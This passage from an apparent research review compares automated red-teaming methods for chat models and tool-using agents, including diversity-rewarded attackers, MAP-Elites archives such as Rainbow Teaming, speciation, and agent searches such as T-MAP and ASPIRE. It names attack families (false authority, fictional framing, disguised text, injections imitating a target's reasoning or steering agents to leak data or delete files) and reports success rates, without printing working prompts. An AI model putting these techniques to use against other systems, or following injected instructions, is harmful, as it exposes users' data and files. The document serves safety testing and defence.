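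A more basic problem is that an attacker can change its wording without changing its strategy. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported the narrowing that Tava later reproduced. They tested two remedies based on randomness. The first rewarded less predictable text whenever the attacker's writing became too predictable. The second adjusted each update to keep predictability roughly constant. The team trained three otherwise identical attackers against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps.

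| | No remedy | Reward for unpredictability | Steady unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The first remedy slightly increased diversity but lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, and increasing its weight by half made the text incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that the first and third attackers almost always presented requests as crime or thriller fiction. The second also used documentaries and training courses, but still relied on a harmless fictional or professional setting. They concluded that a useful diversity reward would have to detect strategies.

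*PIPETTE* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about prompt injection. The attackers it examines could earn their diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, and their estimated coverage of a separate set of attacks stopped improving during training. The paper instead proposes building a dictionary of strategies from past attacks and rewarding the attacker for using strategies it does not yet cover. The dictionary needs continual updates, because otherwise the attacker could keep earning the bonus by repeating the first new strategy it found.

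*CoFiBreak* (2026) applies this approach to conversations of several messages, using language models to label each attack's strategy. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful detailed strategies as the strongest alternative. Counting strategies gives better evidence that attacks differ than embedding distance does, but CoFiBreak has an advantage on this measure because its attacker was rewarded for covering strategies. The list of strategies is also fixed before training, so the reward cannot account for kinds of attack missing from it.

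### Variety without a novelty reward

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the best evidence that a powerful attacker may not need a novelty reward. Wallace and colleagues rewarded it only for valid attacks that worked, and it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in more of the competition scenarios than human red-teamers did.

GPT-Red also found a type of attack that was new to its developers, in which text from an outside source imitates the target's own reasoning. Another research group discovered the same weakness at around the same time. Wallace and colleagues saw this strategy emerge only later in training, after simpler attempts to override instructions. In a difficult test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. An attacker rewarded only for success had therefore found a new and serious weakness, and the 2024 studies did not establish that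 their novelty rewards had done the same.

Some of the variety came from the tasks. GPT-Red attacked agents that browsed the web, read email, used other software and wrote code, and it sometimes attacked through images. Its goals included stealing data, running untrusted programs and deleting files. The reward depended on achieving the assigned goal in the assigned setting, so a trick that worked only in email earned no reward in a coding task. This avoids the loophole in Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak experiment.

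Varied opponents can have the same effect. Suppose an attacker trains against two targets with different weaknesses, each half of the time.

| Attacker's behaviour | Success on target 1 | Success on target 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses false authority | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Always uses disguised text | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Tests the target, then chooses the better family | 50% | 40% | 45% |

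The third attacker gets the most reward, so an attacker rewarded only for success learns to use both families. It must be able to tell the targets apart, because otherwise using both families would get no more reward than using one. GPT-Red could tell them apart by querying them before submitting its final attack.

Wallace and colleagues saw signs of this effect. In early runs with a single target, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training only the attacker also made this more likely, and produced attackers that did worse on unfamiliar targets. Training against many targets, especially ones that resisted different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each target's weakness.

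To test this, they trained an early version against nine fixed models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer. This shows that the attacker adapted to its targets, but the attacks may still belong to the same family, since attacks from one family can differ enough in their details to work on different models. The other evidence is even weaker, because Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity among attacks in the same environment but judged this by reading the attacks and did not measure it.

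When the researchers replayed the competition's human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, it resisted all of them. This offers some indirect evidence that GPT-Red did not miss whole families of attacks that people commonly use, because a target trained without those families might have remained vulnerable to them. But the human attacks were written for older models, and people who could adapt to GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

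The attackers trained by Tava and by Bullwinkel and colleagues settled into a narrower range of attacks even though their targets were also changing. Each faced only one target, while GPT-Red faced many and trained with far more computing power, roughly as much as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. With these differences, we can't tell from the comparison how much of the variety in GPT-Red's attacks came from its targets.

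Even a varied population leaves a gap. In the two-target example, the best attacker never uses disguised text on target 1, although it works 10% of the time. If target 1 learns to resist false authority, disguised text becomes the best option there, but the attacker may have almost stopped trying it. Suppose only one attack in 1,000 against that target still uses disguised text. The chance that a group of 16 contains a successful one is then

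1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.1)¹⁶ ≈ 0.16%,

or about one group in 625. The attacker is back to the problem of almost every attempt scoring zero. A reward for new strategies could help most here, by keeping the second family in use before the target blocks the first. Wallace and colleagues did not train a version of GPT-Red with such a reward, so nobody knows how many second weaknesses it passed over.

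## Archives of different attacks on chat models

A trained attacker that stops writing one family of attacks can lose that family. An archive prevents this by keeping each attack until a better one of the same kind replaces it. Since 2024, several teams have built red-teaming searches around such an archive, mostly using MAP-Elites.

### One iteration of Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues sort prompts by ten categories of harm and ten attack styles, such as role play, slang and false authority. The grid therefore has 100 cells, each holding one prompt. An iteration of their method, Rainbow Teaming, goes as follows:

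1. Pick a stored prompt at random.
2. Pick a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompt scores badly.
3. Have a language model rewrite the stored prompt twice, first for the new cell's harm category and then for its attack style.
4. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
5. Send it to the chat model under test.
6. Have a judge model compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt drew, and pick the more harmful. The judge sees the pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour one position.
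7. Store the new prompt if it wins, and otherwise discard it. An empty cell accepts any prompt.

Ordinary MAP-Elites makes a new candidate first and then works out which cell it belongs to. Choosing the cell first lets the search direct its effort. If F is a cell's score between 0 and 1, the chance of choosing that cell is proportional to e^(−F/0.1). Suppose 90 cells score 0.9 and ten score 0.2. Each weak cell is then about 1,100 times as likely to come up as each strong one, so 99% of the iterations go to the ten weak cells. (The published pseudocode lacks the minus sign, which would send the effort to the strong cells, but the text describes the opposite.)

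The drawback is that nothing confirms that a rewritten prompt has the style of its cell. The harm categories are better verified, because the classifier Llama Guard counted a success only if the response violated the cell's own category. The success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B was still 95%.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the stored prompts drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% from two less guarded models. Each iteration handled a batch of at least 16 prompts, so the search generated at least 32,000 candidates to fill 100 cells.

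### What the two ablations test

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the method against Llama 2-chat 7B. One wrote every new prompt from scratch. The other rewrote stored prompts only within their own cells, so a role-play prompt about fraud could lead only to another role-play prompt about fraud. Both had lower success rates than the full method's 92%, but the paper only plots their rates, without exact figures.

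A parallel experiment on trivia questions gives exact figures for the first comparison. A question exposed a failure if Llama 2-chat 7B answered it worse than the larger 70B version did. Questions that exposed a failure scored 1, and those that only filled an empty cell scored 0.1. The average score was 0.91 when the search reused stored questions and 0.79 when it wrote questions from scratch. If those averages cover only the filled cells, about 90% of the questions in the first archive exposed a failure, compared with 77% in the second. Writing from scratch also filled less of the grid, 90% compared with 97%, and most of the cells it left empty were for short questions.

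Reusing earlier prompts therefore helps, but that is weak evidence that the search objective is deceptive. Refining prompts works better than writing new ones from scratch whenever good prompts are similar to other good prompts, even if the score rises at every step towards the goal.

The within-cell version is closer to a test because it effectively runs a separate hill climb in each cell. If steadily raising the score led to a working attack in every cell, each climb should eventually have found one. The lower success rate suggests that prompts from other cells helped in a way that edits within a cell did not.

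Moving prompts between cells may have helped simply by giving the search a head start. Samvelyan and colleagues expected an effective prompt about criminal planning to work for hacking after small changes, which saves time on any fitness landscape. The within-cell version also lost the preference for weak cells, because it always targeted the cell of a randomly chosen parent. In the example with ten weak cells, it would spend 10% of its iterations on them instead of 99%. The similarity filter may have hurt it too, because a rewrite that keeps both the topic and the style is more likely to resemble the original.

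The ablations do not show whether the winning prompts had low-scoring ancestors, as they would on a deceptive landscape. Samvelyan and colleagues could have checked by recording the score of every parent, then repeating the search with parents drawn only from the higher-scoring half of the archive. A drop in success would show that the low-scoring prompts had been useful.

The ablations show the value of sharing material between 100 objective-driven searches. They don't compare novelty with an objective, because both reduced versions still optimized the prompt in every cell to be more harmful, and neither rewarded prompts for being different.

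### A full grid can still hold one trick

The similarity filter made the stored prompts much more varied. Samvelyan and colleagues measured how much the prompts overlapped in wording, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. With the filter, the success rate was 92% and the overlap 0.42. Without it, success rose to 99% and overlap to 0.79, because the search reused its most effective prompts across many cells. The grid looked equally full in both cases, so a fixed set of cells did not by itself keep the prompts varied, since one trick can satisfy several loosely defined styles.

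The choice of judge also affected which prompts entered the archive. Compared with judging responses in pairs, keeping the prompt that Llama Guard scored higher raised success as measured by Llama Guard but lowered it as measured by GPT-4. Many prompts soon reached the maximum score, after which the archive hardly changed. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the judge can still pick the more harmful of two harmful responses.

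Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, which refines one attack at a time, on 100 specific harmful requests. Both used the same model to write prompts, but Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts and PAIR 2,000. Llama Guard counted successes on 41 requests for Rainbow Teaming and 11 for PAIR. A classifier built for this set of requests also ranked Rainbow Teaming higher, but counted successes on only seven requests for Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR.

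### Keeping more prompts in each cell

A grid with one prompt per cell discards every working attack in a cell except the best. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead keeps every sufficiently different prompt that scores above 0.6. The score is a judge's estimated probability that the response is unsafe, which replaces the pairwise comparison. The method also makes 20 rewrites per iteration.

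Both methods ran for 1,000 iterations from six sets of starting prompts. To make the success rates comparable, the table counts only RainbowPlus's best prompt in each cell. The ranges cover the results from all six sets.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus, best prompt per cell | Prompts RainbowPlus stored, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36–47% | 82–90% | 8,100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3–14% | 66–91% | 7,165 |
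| Qwen2.5-7B | 29–32% | 90–94% | 6,370 |
| Ministral-8B | 54–64% | 96–97% | 10,418 |

These gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them came from the bigger archive, because the scoring and rewriting also changed. The methods ran for the same number of iterations, but they made the same number of queries only if the baseline made 20 rewrites per iteration. The baseline was also much weaker here than in the original study, perhaps because the model that rewrote the prompts had 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

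The thousands of extra prompts do not represent as many separate weaknesses. Dang and colleagues measured overlap only among the best prompts from each cell, because comparing all the prompts would have taken too much computation. By that measure, RainbowPlus's prompts were about as varied as Rainbow Teaming's on three targets and slightly less varied on Gemma. The variety among the roughly 100 prompts within a typical cell is unknown.

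Rainbow Teaming lets a poor prompt into an empty cell, where it can become the parent of a better one. RainbowPlus's threshold of 0.6 admits only prompts that already work fairly well, so on a hard target RainbowPlus may have nothing to build on except its starting prompts. This might partly explain why it succeeded on 6% of 400 requests against GPT-4.1 Nano, while AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that collects its own strategies as it goes, succeeded on 20.5%. Dang and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of a warm-up phase, which AutoDAN-Turbo has. Across all 12 targets, RainbowPlus still had the higher average, 81.1% compared with 77.2%, though many of the figures for competing methods came from earlier papers.

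### Training a specialist for each style

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* combines a grid with reinforcement learning. Its 154 cells cover 14 harm categories and 11 attack styles. Four attacker models divide the styles between them, and every 400 training steps the method reassigns each style, as far as possible, to an attacker that already produces it often. The attacker receives a cell as its assignment and earns

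reward = P(right category) × P(right style) × harmfulness.

An attack with a harmfulness of 0.9 and an 80% chance of having the right category scores 0.58 if the style judge gives it an 80% chance of having the right style, but only 0.07 if that chance is 10%. An attacker therefore cannot score well by using the same style for every assignment.

The table gives the quality-diversity score (the summed harm scores of the filled cells) and the share of cells filled.

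| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1, 40% | 53.2, 66% | 60.0, 46% |
| Fine-tuned attacker, before reinforcement learning | 52.2, 60% | 51.9, 69% | 80.0, 73% |
| Fine-tuned attacker that receives a cell as its assignment | 64.0, 75% | 66.3, 83% | 101.1, 82% |
| Reinforcement learning for harm only | 64.2, 58% | 63.9, 58% | 81.2, 68% |
| GFlowNets | 80.2, 74% | 77.0, 75% | 101.3, 80% |
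| Four specialists | 102.2, 96% | 93.9, 98% | 130.2, 98% |

An attacker trained with GFlowNets writes each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, instead of always writing the one with the highest reward. This keeps some variety without using a grid.

An attacker rewarded only for harm outscored Rainbow Teaming on all three targets, even on a measure that counts variety. But Rainbow Teaming began with the raw prompts, which scored only 6.6 on Llama. The trained attackers first learned from prompts that PAIR had improved, and already scored 52.2 before reinforcement learning began. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well grids work. It is fairer to compare the harm-only attacker with its own starting point. Its total score rose on every target, while the share of filled cells fell by two percentage points on Llama and 11 on Gemma.

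Much of the specialists' advantage seems to come from assigning cells to the attacker. Fine-tuning with assigned cells, without reinforcement learning, roughly matched the harm-only attacker on Llama and beat it on the other two targets. The specialists did considerably better still. On Llama, they beat the harm-only attacker by filling more cells, since the average score in a filled cell was about 0.7 for both.

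The specialists had an advantage because they trained for the same cells that the researchers used to score them. As a check, the researchers relabeled all the attack styles with a model that was not used in training. On Llama, the specialists still scored 96.2, ahead of 71.7 for GFlowNets and 55.4 for the harm-only attacker. Their lead therefore does not depend on how one model labels slang or role play, though it may still depend on the list of styles.

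### Learning which ingredients to combine

Another way to get varied attacks is to combine requests and tactics from a large collection. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that earlier researchers had collected online. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 670 million possible combinations. An earlier method, WildTeaming, picks combinations at random and asks a language model to write an attack from each.

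Adaptive Instruction Composition learns which combinations to pick. In each trial it draws 500 at random, and a small neural network estimates each one's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is. The method then draws a random value for each combination from

r̂ ~ N(μ, σ²),

where μ is the estimated success and σ the uncertainty, and tries the combination with the highest value. The result updates the network. Combinations that have worked once are no longer eligible, so the search cannot simply repeat them.

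If one combination has an estimate of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has an estimate of 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.3, the second gets the higher random value about 26% of the time. The search therefore explores unfamiliar combinations, but only because they might succeed. Novelty search would favour an unfamiliar combination even if the network predicted with certainty that it would fail.

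Zymet and colleagues tested a cautious version, which explores more, and an aggressive one, which concentrates on what has worked. They ran each for 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B.

| | Random combinations | Cautious version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different harmful requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity between successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

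The aggressive version narrowed its search, using each successful request about four times. It still succeeded with more distinct requests than random combination did, because it had five times as many successes overall. Judged by average similarity alone, it would have looked like the worst method for coverage. The cautious version covered the most requests, and its successes were about as varied as those of random combination.

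The objective was a useful guide here, and what the network learned on one target also helped on another. An aggressive version trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25% of trials against Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 9% for random combinations. Zymet and colleagues also compared the learned search with Rainbow Teaming and other methods on a standard set of requests, allowing it up to 150 attempts per request, but they took the other methods' figures from another paper. They did not compare it with novelty search or a grid under the same conditions.

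### MAP-Elites on commercial models and across Gemma generations

Most of these experiments used small open models. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) ran MAP-Elites against three commercial models and a small coding model with no dedicated safety training. The search combined ready-made strategies with simple text encodings. It sorted the results by strategy, encoding and length into a grid of 216 cells, and filled 36 of them.

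GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had different weak spots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambiguous responses to all six strategies, so the best score for each was 0.4. The judge may have contributed to this flat landscape, because it checked for standard refusal phrases and sorted responses into a few broad bands. A polite change of subject could therefore get the same score as a partly useful answer. Mitra used a vague placeholder instead of real harmful requests, so the scores measure how readily the models went along with an attack more than actual harm.

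In a larger study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), Mitra tested four generations of Google's Gemma models, running MAP-Elites three times on each model. Each run used about 10,000 attacks and a grid with axes for strategy, encoding and harm category.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that drew a harmful response | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
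| Stored attacks that the model did not refuse | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Plain requests that drew a harmful response | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Harmful responses in the cybercrime cells | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Harmful responses in the misinformation cells | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Because the archive separates the categories, it shows that more than half of the misinformation attacks on Gemma 4 worked, even though it was the safest model overall. The first version of Mitra's paper counted every response that was not a refusal as a success, which made the success rates two to three times as high as the corrected ones. Even the corrected rates may be too high, since a larger judge confirmed only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts it rechecked.

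Repeated runs on the same model sometimes gave very different results. The success rate for copyright attacks on Gemma 4 was 2.8% in two runs and 69.4% in the third. Each harm category has 36 cells, so these rates match one successful cell in each of the first two runs and 25 in the third. The third run may have found a stepping stone to successful attacks across the category, which is the purpose of Rainbow Teaming's cross-cell rewriting. It may instead have found attacks that the judge wrongly counted as successful, since the larger judge confirmed only five of ten harmful verdicts on copyright. A tester who made only one of the first two runs would have reported almost no successful copyright attacks.

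Neither study shows that MAP-Elites finds more than a search that only maximizes the score. The Gemma paper says the earlier work established this, but the earlier experiments included no such search. Plain requests are a weak baseline for the second study, because each request was tried once, while each cell kept the best of about 35 attempts.

### Species instead of cells

A grid needs a list of categories. Speciation, an alternative from evolutionary computation, groups similar candidates during the search and lets each group breed separately. NEAT, the algorithm in the maze experiments, uses speciation to protect unusual networks. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) tested whether speciation preserves variety among attacks.

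The search began with 50 harmful prompts and used Llama 3.1 8B as both the writer of new prompts and the target. The objective was a moderation system's score for illicit content in the response, reduced by 15% if the target refused. Parents usually came from the same species, but when progress stalled, the search mixed several species. A species that went seven generations without improving could no longer supply parents.

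Shelar and Desell compared two measures of how different two prompts p and q are. The first uses text embeddings:

d = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

The second uses a model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another. It counts two prompts as similar only if each seems to imply the other:

d = 1 − ½[P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)].

They also compared two rules for forming species. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close to that species' best member. Under the chain rule, a prompt can join if it is close to enough of the existing members, even if it is far from the others. Suppose four prompts lie at 0, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.24 along a line, with the best at 0 and a distance limit of 0.10. If the chain rule requires only one close neighbour, it puts all four in one species, although the ends are 0.24 apart. The leader rule, taking the prompts in that order, makes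 two species of two.

These choices produced very different groups on a collection of 3,139 prompts. With embeddings, the chain rule made 167 species, and the largest held 14% of the prompts that belonged to any species. With implication, it made ten, and the largest held 96%. Only 1.7% of members were off topic in the embedding species, compared with 80.6% in the implication species.

When Shelar and Desell adjusted the limits so that both measures linked about 0.5% of pairs, the largest implication species still held 96% of the prompts, so its size was not simply the result of linking more pairs. The problem was that some links joined prompts on unrelated topics, and under the chain rule a few such links can merge whole species. The leader rule reduced this problem, with 6.6% of members off topic. Implication may also be a poor fit for attack prompts, because a request for information does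 not assert anything that another request could follow from.

Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run, alongside a search without species. The table shows medians.

| Search | Species at the end | Share of grouped prompts in the largest species | Average score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader rule | 89 | 4% | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, chain rule | 55 | 21% | 0.80 |
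| Implication, leader rule | 60.5 | 7% | 0.63 |
| Implication, chain rule | 2 | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

The search that collapsed into about two species scored as well as any other. But runs varied so much that the chain rule's advantage could be due to chance. For embeddings, the 95% interval for the difference in average scores was −0.11 to +0.22.

Variety among the 50 best prompts fell in every configuration, and neither rule reliably slowed the fall. Some of the decline was unavoidable, because the 50 best prompts at the start were the 50 starting prompts, which came from four varied datasets. Any search that improves on them replaces that mixture with prompts bred from the more successful ones. Still, keeping 89 species instead of 55 brought no measurable gain in variety, which suggests that the number of species is not a reliable measure of coverage.

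Speciation with embeddings looks better when the best prompts are traced back to their starting topics. Under the chain rule, the highest-scoring group included 21 species with 20 different topic labels. With implication, it included 70 prompts outside any species, which covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from a single starting prompt. The two searches had equal scores, so the scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting fitness, species, diversity and topic coverage together. But starting topics show only what was requested in an attack, not which weaknesses it exposed.

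### What a fixed grid cannot discover

An archive can miss working attacks even in the cells it has filled. Samvelyan and colleagues made 15 archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them. The success rate of prompts from the other three archives then fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the trained model, with the same grid, 39% of the new prompts worked. Many of these would probably have worked on the original model too, so the searches that found the 1,200 training prompts had probably missed other working attacks in the same 100 cells.

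Attacks that fit none of the listed styles are harder to find. All ten styles in Rainbow Teaming describe a single message, so the archive has no cell for the gradual, multi-message attack that worked against agent X. If the rewriting model happened to produce a prompt in a new style, Rainbow Teaming would label it with the requested style and keep it only if it was judged better than the prompt already in that cell. The label would not show that the style was new.

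*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* filled a gap in the list of styles by adding an eleventh, a plain request with no disguise. Under the original ten, a model that answered plain harmful requests would have had a serious weakness with no cell of its own. A label can also be broader than the attacks it covers. Mitra's grid for commercial models includes a multi-turn strategy, but the search sends a single message that imitates a longer conversation.

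A search with a much longer list is still limited to what the list contains. Zymet and colleagues clustered the successful requests and tactics from their cautious search and found that the clusters reflected the categories already in the source collection. The search had learned which known requests and tactics worked on a particular model, which is useful to a safety team, but it could not add new tactics. Dividing attacks into species does not require a list, although every attack in Shelar and Desell's experiment still descended from the same 50 prompts.

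A tester could measure this blind spot using a target with a known weakness to one style of prompt. The tester removes that style from the grid and from the rewriting instructions, runs the search, and has people look for it in both the stored and the discarded prompts. If the style appears only among the discarded prompts, the search can produce it but the archive does not keep it. If it never appears, adding cells to the grid will not help until the rewriting model can produce prompts in that style.

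## Search against agents that use tools

Unlike a chat model, which fails by writing something harmful, a tool-using agent fails by taking a harmful action, such as emailing a private file or deleting a shared folder. An agent can also agree to a harmful request without managing to carry it out, because it may call a tool with the wrong settings, lack a permission or stop halfway. A judge that read only the agent's reply would count some of these attempts as successes.

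### What changes when the agent has to act

*T-MAP* (2026) sorts attack attempts into four levels. At the lowest level, the agent refuses and calls no tools. At the next, it calls a tool but gets an error. In a partial success, it does some of the harmful task but misses a critical step, and in a fully realised attack, it completes the task.

A scale like this gives a search more guidance than a yes-or-no verdict, but credit for partial success can mislead it, as in the earlier example where the refund depended on a false delivery record.

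The log of a long run shows where an attempt stalled, and the order of the tool calls can serve as a descriptor that does not depend on wording. But if the descriptor is based only on actions, all refusals made without a tool call look the same. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Empirical Case Study* that 96% of the requests they wanted to keep apart fell into a single cell, because the agent refused them all without calling a tool.

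Each attempt also requires a full run of the agent. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to ten minutes per attack. At five minutes each, the 15,000 queries that Munshi and colleagues used on each chat model would take 52 days if run one after another. *ASPIRE* reports that, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker, each distinct vulnerability cost $0.51 to find on one benchmark and $2.00 on another. Searches against agents therefore tend to make hundreds of attempts per target, not tens of thousands.

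### Sharing attacks and learning from the log

T-MAP applies MAP-Elites to agents. Its grid has 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight attack styles. The researchers tested it in five environments, where the agent could run code, use Slack, use Gmail, control a web browser or manage files. GPT-5-mini was the target, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the attacks and judged the results.

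They compared five methods:

- **Single attempt:** write one prompt for each cell.
- **Repeated attempts:** keep writing new prompts from scratch, without using earlier results.
- **Refinement within a cell:** rewrite the cell's own prompt, using the log of what the agent did and the judge's explanation of the failure.
- **Standard archive evolution:** adapt a successful prompt from another cell without analysing the log, much as Rainbow Teaming does.
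- **T-MAP:** adapt a successful prompt from another cell, using the logs from both cells and a running record of which tool calls tend to work after which others.

Every method except the single attempt had 300 prompts per environment, in 100 rounds of three. The table gives averages over the five environments. The percentages are shares of the final 64 prompts, so T-MAP ended with a fully realised attack in about 37 cells.

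| Method | Refused | Fully realised | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated attempts | 63.1% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Refinement within a cell | 50.3% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Standard archive evolution | 23.1% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

Moving from refinement to standard evolution adds sharing between cells but also drops the analysis of the log. Arranging four of the methods by these two features separates their effects.

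| | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Each cell on its own | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Prompts shared between cells | 32.5% | 57.8% |

Sharing prompts between cells and using the log each help more when combined with the other. Sharing adds about 22 percentage points without the log and 42 with it, while the log adds about 6 points without sharing and 25 with it. One likely reason is that the log of a refused attempt contains no tool calls, so there is little to learn from it. Sharing spreads the prompts that get past a refusal, and the logs of those attempts show what went wrong afterwards.

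This comparison does not fully separate the effect of feedback from that of sharing, because T-MAP's record of tool calls pools results from every cell. T-MAP was also tested with each of its two sources of feedback removed in turn. The full method realised 58.4% of attacks in that test. Without the record of tool calls, the figure fell to 45.7%, and the share of attempts that ended in an error rose from 11% to 20%. Without the analysis of logs, it fell to 49.8%, and refusals rose from 12% to 16%. Both reduced versions still did at least 13 percentage points better than standard evolution had. No version combined the richer feedback with isolated cells, so the tests do not show how much sharing adds to it.

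The averages also hide large differences between environments.

| Environment | Refinement within a cell | Standard archive evolution | T-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 3.1% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 10.9% | 28.1% | 64.1% |
| Gmail | 15.6% | 10.9% | 46.9% |
| Web browser | 7.8% | 3.1% | 37.5% |
| Files | 40.6% | 71.9% | 84.4% |

When the agent could run code, sharing prompts accounted for most of the improvement. With Gmail and the browser, refinement within a cell did slightly better than standard evolution, so feedback seems to have mattered more there. In the browser, the agent refused 41% of the prompts from standard evolution but completed the harmful task for only 3%.

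Standard evolution's scores rose and then stalled short of a failure, probably more because its edits were poorly informed than because its objective was deceptive. Such a stall is a symptom of a deceptive objective, but T-MAP got much further with the same four-level scale and the same grid, and without any reward for novelty.

T-MAP's lead in distinct tool sequences comes mostly from its higher success rate. It found about 0.6 distinct sequences per working cell, the same as standard evolution, while refinement found 0.9. These ratios are rough because the sequence counts include prompts that the search later replaced. Two different sequences may also exploit the same weakness. T-MAP's prompts were more varied in wording, though, with an overlap of 0.25 compared with 0.45 for standard evolution.

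In another test, the researchers gave the agent two or three sets of tools at once, so that an attack could, for example, take information from email and use it in a program. About 46% of the distinct tool sequences that T-MAP produced crossed from one set to another, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods. Most methods completed fewer attacks with multiple sets than with one.

None of the five methods rewarded novelty, so *T-MAP* is evidence that sharing and feedback help within an objective-driven archive. It does not show whether novelty search would find attacks that all five missed.

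### Exploring, exploiting and doing both

*ASPIRE* tests exploration more directly. Its search has two parts, each run by a language model. One looks for harmful consequences that no test has yet produced. The other repairs attacks that partly worked and tries variations on attacks that fully worked. The researchers ran each part alone and then both together. They counted a vulnerability as a distinct combination of consequence, injection method and the place where the agent read the injected text.

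| Search | Distinct vulnerabilities | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 81 | 40.0% |
| Exploit only | 24 | 45.5% |
| Both | 96 | 52.4% |

Exploiting had a higher success rate than exploring, but it found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. Success rate doesn't measure this narrowing of the search.

The comparison probably exaggerates the value of exploring. The exploit-only version could work only on candidates from an initial inspection of the agent's tools, so it had little to build on. The exploring part was also instructed to find new consequences, which is what the count measures. But a new consequence is better evidence of a new failure than a new wording is.

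The gain from combining the two parts is less certain. In a normal run, each part proposes up to eight tests in each of eight rounds, and the paper does not state whether a part running alone was also given the other's share of tests. If not, the combined search was allowed twice as many tests, which could explain why it found 96 vulnerabilities instead of 81.

The search also depends on a map of the agent's tools and data sources, which it updates after each test. Without this map, the success rate fell to zero.

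Two earlier attack methods succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests against the same agent. They had to achieve a given harmful goal while the agent carried out a given user request. ASPIRE could choose both the goal and the request, which makes success easier. Its higher success rate therefore reflects this freedom as well as a better search rule.

*NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) also compared exploration, mutation and a combination of the two. The combined search chooses its next step based on the last score, which ranges from 0 to 100. Below 50, it jumps to a different part of a large collection of prompts. Between 50 and 80, it tries similar prompts, and from 80 upwards it applies stronger changes. After a perfect score, it moves elsewhere, which makes it less likely to repeat the same success.

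| Search | Average score | Highest score | Attempts above 80, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 42.86 | 100 | 2 |
| Mutation only | 54.79 | 80.42 | 2 |
| Both | 79.76 | 100 | 7 |

The combination did best, but each row is one run of ten attempts from the same starting prompt. The average is also a poor measure of exploration, since a search that finds a failure and moves on will score lower than one that keeps repeating it. Mutation alone had a higher average than exploration alone but never found a top-scoring attack, while exploration found one on its sixth attempt.

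Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target, the judge and the writer of the mutations, so one model's quirks could have affected every part of the test. The framework still works mainly with text, and Pai and colleagues leave attacks through tool calls to future work. Their result is consistent with the one from *ASPIRE* but adds little evidence for it.

### Go-Explore and the effect of chance

Bhatt and colleagues adapted Go-Explore, which stores states and returns to them, to an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. The agent could use files, email, the web and a command line, and some of the files it read contained injected instructions. Any run that triggered a security rule counted as a "finding". A finding counted as a verified attack only if the run visibly showed an injection causing harm, meaning that the agent read the injection and then immediately and successfully carried out a dangerous operation.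 Between 70% and 90% of findings were false positives.

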